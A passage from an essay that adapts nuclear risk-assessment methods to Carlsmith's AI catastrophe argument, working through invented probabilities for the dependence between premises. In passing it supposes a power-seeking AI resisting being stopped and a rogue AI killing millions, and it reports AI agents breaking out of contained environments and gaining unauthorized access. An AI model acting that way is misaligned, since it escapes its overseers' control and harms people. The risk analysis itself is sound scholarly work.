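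For each case, the assessor assigns weights to two hypotheses, that the world corrected the problem or that it failed to, as an analyst does for an impact vector. An applicability weight then reduces the case's influence according to how much the case differs from an AI disaster. The ratings and weights here are also invented.

| Case | Chance that correction failed | Applicability weight | Failures counted | Successes counted |
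|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Covid-19 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Nuclear accidents | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Total | | | 0.27 | 0.23 |

Chernobyl and Three Mile Island share a row because the reaction to one accident probably affected the reaction to the other. The weights are low because the cases differ from premise 5 in two ways. Failing to correct climate change has not cost humanity its control over the world, so counting it as a case of premise 5 overstates the risk. On the other hand, Carlsmith stresses that nuclear contamination doesn't try to avoid being cleaned up, whereas a power-seeking AI would work against the people trying to stop it. A low weight reduces a case's influence but cannot correct for either difference.

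The next step is to state the prior as a number of imaginary cases, s. The question that Troffaes and colleagues put to engineers translates easily. How many disasters of this kind, all of them successfully corrected, would it take to halve your estimate for premise 5? If the answer is four, s is 4. The example uses their suggested limits of 1 and 10. With a prior mean of t, the updated probability of premise 5 is:

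(0.27 + s × t) / (0.5 + s)

The assessor gets a range by repeating the calculation with priors from people who disagree. The table gives the resulting probability that all six premises are true, with the other five at Carlsmith's values.

| Starting value for premise 5 | Total if s = 1 | Total if s = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (superforecasters) | 2.7% | 0.9% |
| 40% (Carlsmith) | 5.7% | 5.2% |
| 48% (after the update on premise 4) | 6.4% | 6.2% |
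| 95% (Soares) | 10.4% | 12.0% |

The range to report is 0.9% to 12%, together with the invented inputs. An assessor who used only the middle two rows would report 5.2% to 6.4%, which would suggest too much precision. In this example, correcting for dependence moves the total by about one percentage point, whereas the disagreement over premise 5 moves it by about eleven. The three historical cases do little to settle that disagreement because together they carry half the weight of a single relevant case.

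Work on adapting nuclear methods to AI has concentrated on parts of the procedure other than dependence. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto et al., 2025) proposes a systematic way to search for hazards, a method that quantifies risks by following causal chains forward and backward, and tools for managing uncertainty. It also provides a workbook for assessors and advice on documenting their reasoning. The causal chains could help with dependence. Working forward from weak institutions would show which premises they affect, and working backward from the catastrophe might reveal routes that bypass a premise. But a chain shows only that a link exists, so assessors would still have to judge its strength.

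### Premises are not interchangeable

The alpha factor model treats the components of a group as interchangeable, but premises are different claims in a fixed order. An assessor who studies the link between premises 4 and 5 learns nothing about the link between premises 3 and 5, so mapping has no counterpart here, and neither does an alpha factor for "a group of six premises".

This rules out the standard parameters but not the rest of nuclear practice. The IAEA recommends putting specific mechanisms into the fault tree wherever possible, and Carlsmith's advice to make a shared driver a premise is equivalent. The network that O'Connor and Mosleh use for generators and pumps also links unlike components through named causes, as the worked example does with institutions. Once the cause is explicit, the assessor has to judge every other premise again with that cause known, because keeping the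 old numbers would count its effect twice.

The dependence may also be negative, which is a harder problem. For reliable pumps, negative dependence is irrelevant because it could lower the joint probability by at most one in a million. For premises 4 and 5, the product of the average probabilities is 26%, but the same two averages would allow a joint probability as low as 5%, which would reduce the total to 1.0%.

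Carlsmith describes how premise 4 might make premise 5 less likely. Suppose a rogue AI system crashed the financial system and killed 50 million people before anyone could stop it. He thinks research bans and intense international cooperation might follow. Soares agrees that this particular disaster might change minds, but he doubts it would happen, because he thinks few AI systems would be able to do that much damage but unable to kill everyone. The two therefore disagree about the sign of the dependence as well as its size, and a beta factor can't represent that disagreement because it can only be positive.

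A single event can also make one premise more likely and another less likely. Carlsmith wrote in 2021 that AI agents breaking out of contained environments or gaining unauthorized access to resources would be important evidence about how well alignment techniques work. OpenAI's agents did both in July 2026. That should make premise 3 more likely, but it could make premises 4 and 5 less likely if it leads developers to tighten their controls.

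### Missing counts

The worked example uses a list of cases that two people happened to mention, not a failure record. People probably remember dangers that got out of hand better than dangers that governments dealt with early, so such a list will tend to leave out successes. Leaving them out inflates the estimate, just as missing single failures inflate α₂.

Suppose the assessor overlooked two problems that the world corrected, each with an applicability weight of 0.2. With Carlsmith's starting value and s = 1, adding them lowers premise 5 from 45% to 35% and the total from 5.7% to 4.5%. This 10-point drop in premise 5 is larger than the 8-point rise, from 40% to 48%, that the whole correction for dependence produced.

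Defenders of the exercise could reply that nuclear analysts must also choose numbers for new equipment without any event counts. An author who multiplies probabilities without considering how the premises depend on each other is also making a choice, by assuming that the conditional probabilities are already right. These points are a reason to examine the dependence, but they don't make the resulting figure reliable.

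### Frequencies and degrees of belief

An alpha factor is a frequency that could be checked against a long enough record, whereas a probability of 48% for premise 5 is a measure of how strongly someone expects something that will happen once or not at all.

Nuclear estimates also contain beliefs, so the contrast isn't complete. An engineer's rating of a worn pump and the mapping-up factor are both judgments. Analysts also face a dependence that exists only in their knowledge, as when they use one uncertain α₂ for two separate pairs of pumps.

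Carlsmith thinks some of the dependence between his premises is of this kind. He sees little reason for the difficulty of alignment to be connected in the world to how soon advanced AI arrives or how well society responds, but a theory may connect them. If Yudkowsky were right about one of them, Carlsmith would take Yudkowsky's views on the others more seriously. In the example of the invented forecaster with two theories, such a link makes the total almost six times as large without any shared cause in the world.

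After several hundred pump failures, the choice of prior hardly affects the estimate. The premises of an AI risk argument offer no repeated trials, so two forecasters who start far apart can stay far apart. They can at least write down in advance how much a specific event, such as a smaller AI disaster, would change their estimate for each premise and, if it happens, check whether their estimates changed by that much.

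### Borrowed precision

The screening value of 0.1 for beta came from experience with equipment in power plants, and no one has any reason to think that premises about AI are linked to the same degree. Borrowing it as a shortcut would therefore make an estimate look more rigorous than a guess without giving it better support. One way to apply it is to give a 10% weight to complete overlap between premises 4 and 5 and a 90% weight to independence. Their joint probability is then 0.9 × 26% + 0.1 × 40% = 27.4%, and the total is 5.4%.

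Even INL's priors, which rest on real failures, have changed substantially when analysts changed an assumption. Premise probabilities are even less stable. Carlsmith says his central estimate varies between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he has in mind. When he tried low and high values for every premise, he got totals from 0.1% to 40% according to his comments on the draft, and from about 1% to 40% in the later version.

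He also drew each premise's value at random from a range, which gave a narrower spread of totals, and he warns that this method misses some of the correlations. Independent draws are rarely high for every premise, so high and low values tend to cancel. A real pessimist is likely to give most of the premises high values, as Soares does. Ignoring dependence can therefore make the range too narrow as well as the central estimate too low. An assessor who uses random draws should first draw a general outlook, such as one of the two theories in the invented example, and then draw premise values that go with it.
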